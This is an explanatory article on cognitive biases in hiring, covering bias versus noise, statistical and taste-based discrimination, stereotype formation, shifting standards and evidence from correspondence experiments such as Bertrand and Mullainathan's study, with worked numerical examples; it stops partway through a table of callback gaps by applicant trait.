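# Cognitive biases in hiring: stereotyping, conformity, blindness to one's own bias, and the standard for automated systems

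## What a hiring decision is and what counts as bias in it

Cognitive biases in hiring are systematic errors that people make when they judge candidates for a job. A manager reading an application may assume that the applicant has the traits he associates with her age, sex or ethnic group. If a colleague has praised another candidate, the manager may adopt that view without noticing, and he will probably think himself less prone to such errors than the colleague. Psychologists study these errors as faults of judgement, economists study their effects on who gets work and on what terms, and courts consider them when deciding what an employer may lawfully do. Employers now also use software for part of the judging, which raises the question of what standard the software should meet.

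The word "bias" has slightly different meanings across these fields, and this causes much of the disagreement about hiring. It helps to begin with the information available to the people who judge a candidate (the evaluators).

### One vacancy, from advertisement to offer

Suppose a hospital advertises for a purchasing coordinator, someone to order supplies, chase late deliveries and keep to a budget. A hundred and forty people apply, and a recruiter has one working day to narrow them to eight, which leaves a little over three minutes for each application. She sees job titles, dates, schools and a covering letter, nearly all of it the applicant's own account. She also sees a name, which often reveals the applicant's sex and may suggest an ethnic origin. She does not see how well anyone did in their previous jobs or why they left.

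Eight applicants get a callback, which is a positive reply from the employer, in this case an invitation to an interview. The head of purchasing and a ward manager talk to each of them for 45 minutes. They learn how the candidate speaks, looks and explains past work, but they don't see the candidate do the job, such as dealing with a supplier who has sent the wrong gloves. Many employers add further steps. *Employee Selection*, a textbook chapter from Academic Media Solutions, lists psychological and employment tests, background investigations and reference checks alongside the application form and the interview. The hospital asks for references from people the candidates have picked.

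The two interviewers, the recruiter and a finance director then meet as a committee. The finance director has met none of the candidates and relies on what the others report. Each member knows some facts that the others don't, and now also hears what the others think. The committee makes an offer to its first choice without knowing whether she has a better one elsewhere. A year later the hospital will know how she performs, but it can never find out how the other 139 would have done.

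A hiring decision is a forecast of job performance, and the evidence for it is weak at every stage. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that even the best research-based way of selecting candidates does not predict performance perfectly, "because that's impossible".

Any evaluator who reaches a conclusion about a candidate has to go beyond the evidence in the file, and some philosophers call whatever lets her do so a bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends this "functional" account. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not turn a flat retinal image into a scene with depth. Johnson holds that social assumptions work in the same way, and that whether a particular one is good or bad is a separate matter. A recruiter who assumes that five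 years in a hospital storeroom are good preparation for the job and one who assumes that men drive harder bargains are both going beyond their evidence.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a narrower account, in which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. He also allows a neutral sense of the word, as when people call a coin biased, though Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one. The narrower sense is the useful one for hiring, where a bias is a systematic error in judgement that pushes in one direction.

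### Bias and noise

Evaluators also make errors that don't lean in any one direction. This unsystematic variation between judgements of the same candidate is called noise. To see how noise differs from bias, suppose that one of the eight candidates would earn a performance rating of 70 out of 100 if the hospital hired her. Two panels of four evaluators try to predict that rating.

| | Scores | Average | Bias (average error) | Noise (spread around the average) | Mean squared error |
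|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 62, 62, 64, 64 | 63 | −7 | 1 | 50 |
| Panel B | 62, 64, 76, 78 | 70 | 0 | about 7.1 | 50 |

Every evaluator on both panels misses by six or eight points. On Panel A they all miss low, and on Panel B half miss high. The last column uses an equation that Kahneman gave Nesterak, in which the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. That is 49 plus 1 for Panel A and 0 plus 50 for Panel B, so by this measure the panels are equally inaccurate.

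The two panels go wrong in different ways, though, and need different remedies. Averaging the scores completely corrects Panel B's error but does nothing for Panel A's. Twenty more evaluators with Panel A's habits would only make the hospital surer of a score of 63. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. When a team's shots land systematically off target, a spectator can predict roughly where the next one will go. Nobody can predict Panel B's next score, and the candidate's prospects depend on which evaluator she happens to meet.

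Both panels include a score of 62, and the score alone doesn't show which kind of error produced it. Kahneman holds that noise can be seen only in statistics, whereas bias can be seen in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman. That is true if somebody knows the reason. Rejected applicants seldom do, so in practice bias, too, is detected mostly as a pattern across many decisions.

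An employer can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several evaluators the same case and looking at the spread of their answers. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. Measuring bias requires the right answer or a substitute for it, and on the day of the decision the hospital has no 70 to compare with. Researchers and courts have settled on different substitutes, which amount to three different tests.

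### Three tests of bias

*The prediction test.* A judgement fails this test if it misses later performance in a systematic direction. Personnel psychologists have given the idea an exact form for groups. The professional guidelines for employee selection, SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), count a test as biased if it systematically predicts too much or too little for people in a group whose defining trait has nothing to do with the job. (SIOP is the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.) Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, set out the standard check, which fits an equation to people's scores and their later performance:

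performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group) + error

"Group" is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups, so people with the same score have the same expected performance. If only b₂ differs from zero, members of one group are expected to do better than members of the other by a fixed amount at every score. If b₃ differs from zero, an extra point on the test predicts a larger gain in performance in one group than in the other. Suppose older recruits who scored 70 on the hospital's work test averaged 65 in the job, and younger recruits with the same score averaged 60. An evaluator who expects the same of both will underrate the older recruits, overrate the younger ones, or do both.

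The *irrelevant-fact test* is to change one fact that has no bearing on the job, leave everything else in the file the same, and see whether the judgement changes. American courts apply a version of this test when they ask whether an employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". Economists call the effect it measures direct discrimination. The test has the great advantage of working without knowledge of who would have performed well, but someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant.

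*The equal-treatment test* is whether equally qualified people have the same chance. Kelly connects bias with the norm of treating like cases alike, so the test depends on what makes cases alike. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as different treatment of "ostensibly 'equal' agents" because of their observable identities, and adds that one often has to specify in what respects they are equal. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, explain that a researcher can call two people equally qualified if their files match, if they would be equally productive in the job, or if they started out with the same abilities before schools and earlier employers treated them differently. Under the first definition, the equal-treatment test is the same as the irrelevant-fact test. Under the other two, it is a different and more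 demanding standard, because the files themselves may reflect earlier unfairness.

A judgement can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1978, the department had made its 2,000 female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because women on average live longer and so draw more monthly payments. Both sides accepted that generalisation as true, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The surcharge passes the prediction test as a forecast of what each group would cost, but it fails the irrelevant-fact test, since a woman took home less than a man on the same salary purely because of her sex, and many of those women would not outlive the average man. The Court ruled the surcharge unlawful and compared it to hiring, where an employer filling a job that requires height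 may not refuse a tall woman because women on average are too short.

The department made the serious argument that without the surcharge, men as a class would subsidise women as a class. The Court answered that fairness between classes was a matter for the legislature, and that the statute protects individuals. The equation above shows that the conflict extends well beyond pensions. Whenever b₂ differs from zero, an evaluator who ignores the group will mispredict for at least one of the two groups, and taking account of it makes the judgement depend on group membership. With only that score to go on, even a careful evaluator cannot satisfy both tests. Better information about individuals can ease the conflict. The Court remarked that part of the difference in lifespan might come from men's heavier smoking, and an evaluator can find out whether a person smokes.

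In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a rule that ignored race but still kept out people who could do the work. Until 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It then dropped that policy but required a high school diploma to transfer out of the department. The requirement passes the irrelevant-fact test because Black and white workers with the same schooling were treated the same. But according to the opinion on FindLaw, the company had not meaningfully studied whether a diploma was related to performance, and employees without one who were hired before the rule continued to do the work satisfactorily. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. So among workers equally able to do the job, the rule excluded a much larger share of the Black workers. The Court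 found the requirement unlawful even without intent to discriminate.

Bohren and colleagues use *Griggs* to illustrate what they call systemic discrimination, in which unfairness in one place (here the schools) passes into another through a neutral rule. It is harder to say whether the person who applies such a rule is biased. Johnson imagines a Dr. R, who judges applicants to a mathematics programme on standardised test scores alone and deliberately avoids learning their gender. Johnson suggests that if unequal access to test preparation explains women's lower scores, one could argue that Dr. R's method is still biased against women. A critic could fairly answer that the fault lies in the unequal access and that Dr. R has made no error of judgement. Duke Power is less innocent, since a vice-president testified that the company set its requirements on its own judgement that they would generally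 improve the workforce, and nobody had checked whether they did.

It is also possible to treat everyone alike and predict badly. Suppose the ward manager scores every candidate ten points above what that person would later earn. Irrelevant facts don't affect her scores, and equally qualified people get equal marks. A review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar example against him, a basketball referee who misapplies the same rule in the same way to both teams. Kelly's definition makes the referee biased, because he departs from the rules systematically. The reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent, which seems closer to how most people use the word "biased". Uniform generosity doesn't change the candidates' ranking, so none of them loses the job because of it, although it may lead the hospital to fill a post that it should have advertised again. Errors change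 who gets hired when they affect some candidates more than others.

### Dislike and inference

Economists classify unequal treatment by its cause. *Taste-based discrimination* is treating people differently because one dislikes their group, even at a cost to the employer. In the original model, which Onuchic traces to the economist Gary Becker in 1957, Black and white workers are equally productive, but some employers dislike hiring Black workers.

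*Statistical discrimination* is treating individuals differently because of beliefs about their group's average, with no dislike of the group. An employer who cannot observe productivity directly uses group membership, along with other information, to estimate it. The employer's belief about the group may be accurate or false.

Either kind of discrimination can produce the same rejection letter, and both fail the irrelevant-fact test. Only statistical discrimination can pass the prediction test, and only if the belief behind it is accurate, as it was in *Manhart*. The diploma rule in *Griggs* fits neither description. Onuchic also disputes a common reading of the statistical theory, that discrimination is regrettable but efficient and so not worth fighting. In several of that literature's models, the outcomes are inefficient as well as unequal, for instance because employers never learn enough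 about the workers they initially doubted.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about bias in hiring comes from three sources, each of which provides evidence on only some of the tests.

In a laboratory experiment, people judge invented candidates under controlled conditions. The researcher can vary nearly anything about a candidate, or about what other evaluators appear to think, and can ask participants for their reasons. Laboratory experiments are therefore the best way to find out how an error arises, but a poor way to find out how often it occurs at work, because nobody gets or loses a job. In *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, published by IZA World of Labor, Louis Lippens, Brecht Neyt and Stijn Baert add that participants may give the answers they think are respectable, and that experimenters cannot randomise factors such as a country's labour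 laws.

A correspondence experiment applies the irrelevant-fact test to real employers on a large scale. Researchers send fictitious applications to actual vacancies, alike except for one randomly assigned trait, often signalled by the name, and count callbacks. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in callbacks beyond what chance would produce comes from the name and what it signals. The experiment cannot show what happens after the callback, whether in the interview, in the committee or after the offer. Lippens and colleagues point out that most of these experiments cover entry-level jobs advertised online, which leaves out senior posts and jobs that people find through acquaintances. It is also hard to separate employers' dislike of a group from their inferences about its members.

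There is a deeper limit, which follows from the design itself. By giving both applicants the same file, the researcher removes exactly the kind of inequality that was at issue in *Griggs*. Bohren and colleagues devised an experiment to put it back, in which hiring managers rate three sets of résumés:

- Set A has distinctively white names and work experience typical of what white applicants manage to obtain.
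- Set B has distinctively Black names and that same experience.
- Set C has distinctively Black names and the thinner experience that Black applicants end up with after earlier employers have discriminated against them.

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the name. Comparing A with C measures the total disadvantage, and the difference between B and C is the part due to earlier discrimination. The design works only because the researchers decide in advance that the applicants in sets A and C count as equally qualified.

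The remaining source, company records, covers real decisions at every stage. It is the only source that can link an evaluator's score to years of actual work, which the prediction test requires. But the records contain performance ratings only for the people the company hired. The hospital will have a rating for only one of its 140 applicants. If it hires only people who score above 80 on its work test, its records cannot show how those who scored 60 would have done, and the test will tend to look less informative than it is.

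Aguinis and Culpepper describe an ongoing dispute over how far to correct for this. Some psychologists hold that studies of current employees need little or no correction. Their critics reply that hardly any employer hires at random, so some selection has nearly always taken place. The first camp answers that a correction would need information about the original applicants, which is typically missing. Records have another weakness as a check on interview scores, since a performance rating is often a supervisor's opinion, open to the same errors.

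## How stereotypes change the judgement of a candidate

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are typically like, and it may be accurate, exaggerated or false. Evaluators who know little about a candidate tend to fill the gaps with stereotypes. Economists have mostly studied how stereotypes shift an evaluator's estimate of a candidate's ability. Psychologists have found that stereotypes can also change what the evaluator thinks the job requires and what she means when she calls a candidate good.

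### The group average as evidence

A test score measures ability imperfectly. An applicant who scores 60 may really be a 60, or she may be a 52 who had a good day. An evaluator who knows this will pull the score towards what she expected beforehand. In the standard model of statistical discrimination, what she expected is the average of the applicant's group:

estimated ability = (1 − r) × believed group mean + r × individual score

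Here r is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. If r = 0, the score contains no information about ability and the evaluator has only the group average to go on, while at r = 1 the score is enough by itself and she can ignore the group average.

Suppose the hospital's recruiter believes that applicants from the north of the country average 50 and applicants from the south 46, and that one applicant from each region scores 60 on the work test. With r = 0.5, she puts the northerner's ability at 55 and the southerner's at 53. With a better test, at r = 0.8, her estimates are 58 and 57.2. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, although her opinion of southerners hasn't changed.

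A two-point difference in estimated ability can decide who gets an interview, because a shortlist has a cut-off. If the recruiter invites everyone whose ability she estimates at 55 or more, then with r = 0.5 a northerner needs a score of 60 and a southerner needs 64. Southerners who score 61 or 62 are therefore not invited, while northerners with the same scores are.

If the groups do average 50 and 46, the recruiter's estimates pass the prediction test but still fail the irrelevant-fact test. If both groups average 50, people who score 60 have an average ability of 55 whichever group they belong to, and the whole gap between the recruiter's estimates for the two groups is error. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) points out that an employer can make this kind of mistake without faulty reasoning. She may have the right figure for the population but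 not know that mainly the stronger members of one group apply. Experience won't necessarily correct her, because she gets no feedback on the people she turns away.

Their model also allows for false beliefs about r. Suppose the recruiter thinks that both groups average 50 but trusts southerners' scores less, perhaps because she doesn't know the southern schools. If she uses r = 0.8 for northerners and 0.5 for southerners, she adjusts a score of 60 to 58 for a northerner and 55 for a southerner, and a score of 40 to 42 and 45. Her distrust therefore hurts strong southerners and helps weak ones. Since she wants only eight people out of 140, she chooses from the top of the range, where southerners are at a disadvantage.

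A recruiter with a false belief about a group can make the same decisions as one who dislikes it. Another recruiter might correctly believe that both groups average 50, but dislike southerners and demand an estimated ability of 57 from them instead of 55. With r = 0.5, she too requires a score of 64, so the two recruiters can't be distinguished by whom they accept and reject. Data on performance don't settle the matter either. A researcher who finds that both groups perform equally well, and that employers favour one of them, will blame dislike unless she considers that the employers may be mistaken. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tried to separate dislike from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether the beliefs behind it were accurate.

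Their own experiment shows how this can mislead a researcher. Workers answered a series of questions. Employers then saw 20 profiles, which gave each worker's country, sex, age and details such as favourite drinks and films, but nothing about performance, and named the highest wage they would pay. They offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men. Yet the Americans had done slightly better than the Indians (the difference could be due to chance), so by the usual reasoning the employers were prejudiced against Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what they expected, they said Americans would do much worse. That mistake explained most of the gap. When the employers received the true averages and ten more profiles, their offers moved towards the facts, which would be surprising if the belief had merely been a cover for dislike. This was a game with small stakes,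 though, and a manager who has held such beliefs for twenty years may be harder to persuade.

Quartz's *Why employers favor men* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of beliefs in another way. Employers saw workers' grades on an easy quiz and earned more if the person they hired did well on a hard one. When they heard that men did slightly better on average, they were much less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same grade. The researchers then hid the workers' sex and described the women as born in odd-numbered months and the men as born in even-numbered ones. Employers chose the "odd-month" workers 37% of the time, compared with 43% when they were told the workers were women. Few employers are likely to dislike people for being born in an odd-numbered month, so a belief about averages is enough to make employers avoid a group.

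### How a small difference comes to look large

The signal model takes the believed averages as given. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain where such beliefs might come from and why they tend to err in a particular direction. On their account, people who think about a group first recall the kind of member that sets it apart from other groups, which need not be the most common kind. They call a type "representative" of a group if it has a high value of this ratio:

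representativeness = share of the type in the group ÷ share of the type in the comparison group

Florida makes people think of pensioners, although only about 17% of its residents are elderly and more are between 19 and 44 than in any other age bracket. People make this association because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of residents over 65.

People then give representative types too much weight. In one version of the model, the evaluator multiplies each type's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is 0, her beliefs are correct. The table shows what happens if θ is 1, for two groups of weak, solid and outstanding workers with abilities of 30, 50 and 70.

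| | Weak | Solid | Outstanding | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners, true shares | 20% | 70% | 10% | 48 |
| Southerners, true shares | 25% | 70% | 5% | 46 |
| Northerners, believed shares | 15.1% | 66.0% | 18.9% | 50.8 |
| Southerners, believed shares | 30.1% | 67.5% | 2.4% | 44.5 |

Outstanding workers are twice as common among northerners as among southerners, so their ratio is 2 and the evaluator gives them double weight when picturing northerners. For southerners the ratio is one half. The evaluator correctly believes that northerners are better on average, but puts the difference at 6.3 points when it is really 2, even though seven in ten people in both groups are solid workers. Bordalo and colleagues prove that the believed averages are further apart than the true ones whenever the ratio rises or falls steadily from the lowest type to the highest, as it does here.

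They suggest that beliefs about women and mathematics follow this pattern. In the 2013 SAT, the American college entrance test, men averaged 531 out of 800 in mathematics and women averaged 499. The two distributions overlapped almost entirely, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Ordinary people fill most jobs, but an evaluator who has the perfect scorers in mind will overrate the difference between an ordinary man and an ordinary woman.

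To test the mechanism on groups with no history of prejudice, the researchers showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In the control version, 13 girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green, as did the boys. The other version changed only the boys' green shirts, to blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The share of answers that wrongly named the rarer colour as a group's most common one rose from 35% to 46%. Across six samples with similar designs and 741 participants in total, the effect averaged 9.3 percentage points and was in the predicted direction in five. Recalling shirt colours is very different from judging job applicants, and the researchers accept that other shortcuts also affect recall, such as how often people have come across something. Still, the result suggests that a manager's impression of one group of applicants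 may depend partly on which other group she compares it with.

### Stereotypes of people and stereotypes of jobs

A belief about a group affects a hiring decision only in combination with a belief about the job. The psychologist Madeline Heilman based her 1983 "lack of fit" model on this idea. *Women at Work*, a review of research on gender stereotypes, explains how this happens. People see women as communal (caring and considerate) but not as agentic (assertive and ambitious). Many male-dominated jobs seem to require agency, so evaluators expect women to be less competent in them. A manager who thinks a hospital purchasing coordinator's job is to negotiate hard with suppliers could therefore consider a woman a poor choice, while one who thinks the job is to support the wards could consider her a good choice. The review also distinguishes these descriptive stereotypes, about what women are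 like, from prescriptive ones about how they ought to behave.

Stereotypes of jobs change over time. Koenig and colleagues (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, pooled studies of how people picture a leader. They found that people pictured leaders as masculine, and that men did so more than women. But the stereotype had become less masculine over the decades, and it was less masculine for educational organisations and middle-ranking posts.

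*A Meta-Analysis of Gender Stereotypes and Bias in Experimental Simulations* (Koch, D'Mello and Sackett, 2015) provides the main laboratory evidence on how stereotypes affect decisions. It combines 136 results from experiments in which 22,348 participants judged invented candidates or employees. Participants preferred men for jobs that men dominate and showed no strong preference for either sex in other jobs. Lack of fit would explain the first result, but it should also put men at a disadvantage in jobs that women dominate. Giving participants more information did not reliably reduce the preference for men, but information that clearly showed high competence did.

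The average preference in these experiments was small, but a small bias can matter a good deal in a competitive selection. *Bias in Context*, which combines a meta-analysis of recent hiring experiments with simulations, concludes that small biases in evaluations have big consequences. Suppose half of the hospital's 140 applicants are women, both sexes are equally able, and bias lowers women's ratings relative to men's by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). If the eight highest-rated applicants get interviews, a man's chance of being among them is about 6.3% and a woman's about 5.2%. The man's chance is more than a fifth higher because the shortlist comes from the top of the range, where there are few applicants and a slight shift in ratings changes the proportions of men and women most.

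Real employers behave somewhat differently from laboratory participants. Galos and Coppock (2023) found that men have an advantage in male-dominated occupations and women in female-dominated ones, as lack of fit implies. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) also found a bias against men in female-typed jobs, but found that the bias against women in male-typed jobs had disappeared or slightly reversed from 2009 onwards.

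Traits other than sex also carry stereotypes. In 2002, the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues published a more general scheme that places any group on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Huzoaica (2026) describes the current version, in which warmth covers friendliness and morality, and competence covers ability and assertiveness. In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ratings on these two dimensions alone can predict how employers treat an applicant. They collected callback rates for 592 signals, such as names, from 21 correspondence experiments, and asked a separate online group to rate the same signals for warmth and competence.

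The ratings predicted differences in callbacks in the experiments on race and gender, where names indicated the candidate's group. The link was inconsistent for sexuality and disability, and a more favourable view of parents did not reliably go with more callbacks. One possible reason is that mentioning a child or a disability also makes an employer think about hours and equipment, which a rating of someone's character would miss. The raters were members of the general public, not the employers. Their impressions of names help predict employers' decisions, but the study does not show whether those impressions cause the decisions.

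### Moving the standard

So far, the evaluator has held all candidates to one standard. But the social psychologist Monica Biernat has argued that people often judge members of a group against what they expect of that group, so that "good" means "good for a woman" or "good for someone his age". At r = 0.5, for example, the recruiter puts the northerner at 55, which is 5 points above what she expects of northerners, and the southerner at 53, which is 7 points above what she expects of southerners. The southerner may well get warmer praise in her written comments, even though the northerner will still get the job.

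Biernat and her colleagues tested this in 1991 by asking people to judge men and women either in objective units, such as inches and dollars, or on subjective scales, such as short to tall. The stereotypical differences were clear in the objective units and smaller on the subjective scales. In 1997 Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz reported that evaluators set lower minimum standards for women and Black applicants, but wanted more evidence before concluding that they had real ability. Such evaluators could readily shortlist members of a group and still be reluctant to offer them the job. Their written comments would also be a poor guide to whether they were biased, because they can call two candidates "excellent" while estimating their abilities differently.

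Evaluators can also settle on a candidate first and then decide what the job requires. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. The file described either a man or a woman, who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little experience on the street. Participants treated whichever strengths the man had as the ones a police chief needs, though they did not think a woman with the same file was less streetwise or less educated. When the post was a professorship in women's studies, evaluators shifted the criteria in favour of the woman. Participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate.

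This error is very hard to detect in a single case. An evaluator who says "we needed someone with street experience" is giving a job-related reason that she may sincerely believe. Only a comparison with the other files shows that she would have asked for education if the man had had that instead.

In six studies of job and college admissions decisions, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004, *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*) found that participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to those of the competitors. They did this with both sex and race, whether they wanted to favour their own group or another one. The paper uses *casuistry* to mean reasoning that makes a biased choice look impartial, including to the person making it. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, participants who discriminated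 by age in a simulated hiring task likewise said that expertise had been very important to them and age only slightly so. A statement forbidding discrimination made them give even more credit to expertise.

The police chief study in *Constructed Criteria* is better evidence of how criteria could shift than of how often they do so at work, or in whose favour. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, revisited this line of work and compared his explanation with three others. Evaluators might simply see what they expect to see in a candidate, favour the woman because of liberal ideals, or guess what the study is about and answer accordingly. Tierney and colleagues also warn that many published findings, perhaps most, do not readily replicate.

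### Whether an accurate stereotype would be a fair guide

Social scientists disagree about how accurate stereotypes are, partly because they define the word differently. One tradition in sociology regards stereotypes as inherently false and derogatory, a product of their holders' prejudices. Economists who write about statistical discrimination have usually assumed that employers know the true group averages. Many social psychologists hold that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" that people often exaggerate.

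Bordalo and colleagues summarise studies of how accurate stereotypes are. Many studies of beliefs about race and gender, including several that the psychologist Lee Jussim has reviewed, found them roughly right, while others found that people overestimated or underestimated the true differences. The evidence of exaggeration is clearer for beliefs about age and politics. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". This is a fair summary of the mixed evidence, and it gives an evaluator little reason to trust her own beliefs about a particular group. Even when she is right about the population, she may be wrong about the people who apply for her vacancy.

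Defenders of accurate stereotypes reasonably argue, though, that an evaluator who ignores a true belief that bears on performance loses information and predicts less well. We can use the signal model to calculate how much less well. Suppose that northerners and southerners average 50 and 46, that there are equal numbers of each, that ability within each group has a standard deviation of 10, and that r is 0.5. An evaluator who uses the correct group averages then has a mean squared error of 50, compared with about 51 if she uses the overall average of 48 for everyone. The accurate stereotype therefore reduces her error by about 2%. If she ignores the group but finds a better test, with r = 0.8, her error falls to about 20.

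The accurate stereotype also reveals little about two particular people. If a northerner and a southerner both score 60, the northerner has the higher expected ability, 55 against 53. But abilities vary so much among people with the same score that the southerner would be the more able of the two about 42% of the time.

The gain also disappears quickly if the evaluator exaggerates the gap between the groups. In this model, someone who believes the gap is twice its true size predicts no better than someone who ignores the group, and any greater exaggeration makes her predictions worse. The evaluator in the table above believed the gap was more than three times its true size. An employer would therefore have to know the size of the gap among her own applicants, to within a factor of two, before using it could improve her decisions.

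The case for using group averages is strongest when the evaluator knows almost nothing else about the individual. An employer who hires thousands of people might also find even a 2% gain worth having. But using the average harms individuals whom it does not describe, which was the Supreme Court's objection in *Manhart*. A belief about a group may also be accurate partly because of discrimination. In a model that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1973, employers' beliefs about a group can help cause the difference in productivity that they expect. If employers doubt that southerners have a skill and so seldom reward them for it, southerners have less reason to acquire it, and the employers' belief will match the results of a survey taken a few years later.

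## What experiments with fictitious applications show

Theories of stereotyping explain why an employer might treat two equally good applicants differently, but not how often this happens or how much it harms the applicant. Most of the evidence on both comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers have sent employers about 1.4 million fictitious applications over the past two decades.

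### How the experiment works

Fictitious written applications avoid two problems with an earlier method, in which researchers sent a Black and a white actor to apply for the same job. The researchers matched the actors for height, dress and manner and trained them for several days, but critics objected that no training makes two people identical. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could, without meaning to, behave in ways that produced the expected result.

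*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) made the paper version widely known. Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers so that a Boston résumé could go to a Chicago firm and vice versa. They then sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones.

The researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common in one race than in the other. They also asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such. For each job advertisement they typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.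 Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, so they could tell which kind of applicant an employer was calling.

The same procedure works for any trait that an application can mention, including a spell of unemployment, and researchers have since used it to test software as well. Suppose that someone tries it with northern and southern names and gets these results:

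| | Applications | Callbacks | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern names | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Southern names | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The callback ratio is 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75. One can report this as 25% fewer callbacks for southerners, 33% more for northerners, or a gap of five percentage points, and the choice considerably affects how large the result sounds.

Chance also affects the ratio. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, use a standard formula for the uncertainty in its logarithm:

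standard error = √(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.098

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.62 to 0.91, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 100 applications per group and the same callback rates, the interval would run from 0.41 to 1.38, and the experimenter could not rule out equal treatment.

### Black and white names in the United States

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. The callback rate for Black names was therefore about 0.67 times the rate for white names, a gap usually quoted as 50% more callbacks for white names.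 A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

A stronger résumé brought white applicants nearly 30% more callbacks but helped Black applicants less, so the racial gap in callbacks was wider among applicants with stronger résumés. Employers who called themselves "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black applicants no better than other employers did.

These results left open whether a few employers discriminate heavily or most discriminate a little. To find out, Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They chose 108 companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, and applied to each for up to 125 entry-level jobs in different counties. For each job they sent four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair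 and a distinctively white name on the other. They sent more than 83,000 applications in all, and employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%, a callback ratio of about 0.92. Kline and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller than in most earlier work partly because very large employers may be less biased, and partly because the same percentage-point gap is proportionally smaller when so many applicants hear back. The well-known 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the gap at large American companies.

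The gap also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap itself. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with at most about one of them expected to be a false positive. Those 23 firms accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

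Most firms seem to discriminate mildly, so the other 85 cannot be assumed to treat everyone alike. The data are consistent with no firm favouring Black names. Discrimination also varies between jobs within a firm. The researchers calculate that at least 7% of all the jobs in the experiment discriminated against Black names, and at least 20% of those at the 23 firms, but the true shares could be much higher.

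Location made little difference, but industry explained about half of the variation between firms. Discriminating firms were especially common in car sales and servicing, general merchandise, and restaurants and bars. The gaps tended to be smaller at more profitable firms and at federal contractors. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no such difference for federal contractors, but their experiment was far smaller.

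### Age, disability and other traits

Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert combined 306 experiments on ten kinds of trait, published between 2005 and 2020. The first column of figures below comes from the final version of their analysis (2023), as summarised by IZA World of Labor. The other two come from *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, for which Lippens (2025) collected 3,418 estimates from 283 studies. His adjusted figures allow for the likelihood that small studies get published mainly when they find large gaps.

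| Trait of the applicant | 2023 analysis | 2025 data, unadjusted | 2025 data, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African origin | 41% fewer callbacks | 41% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Black | – | 25% fewer | 17% fewer |
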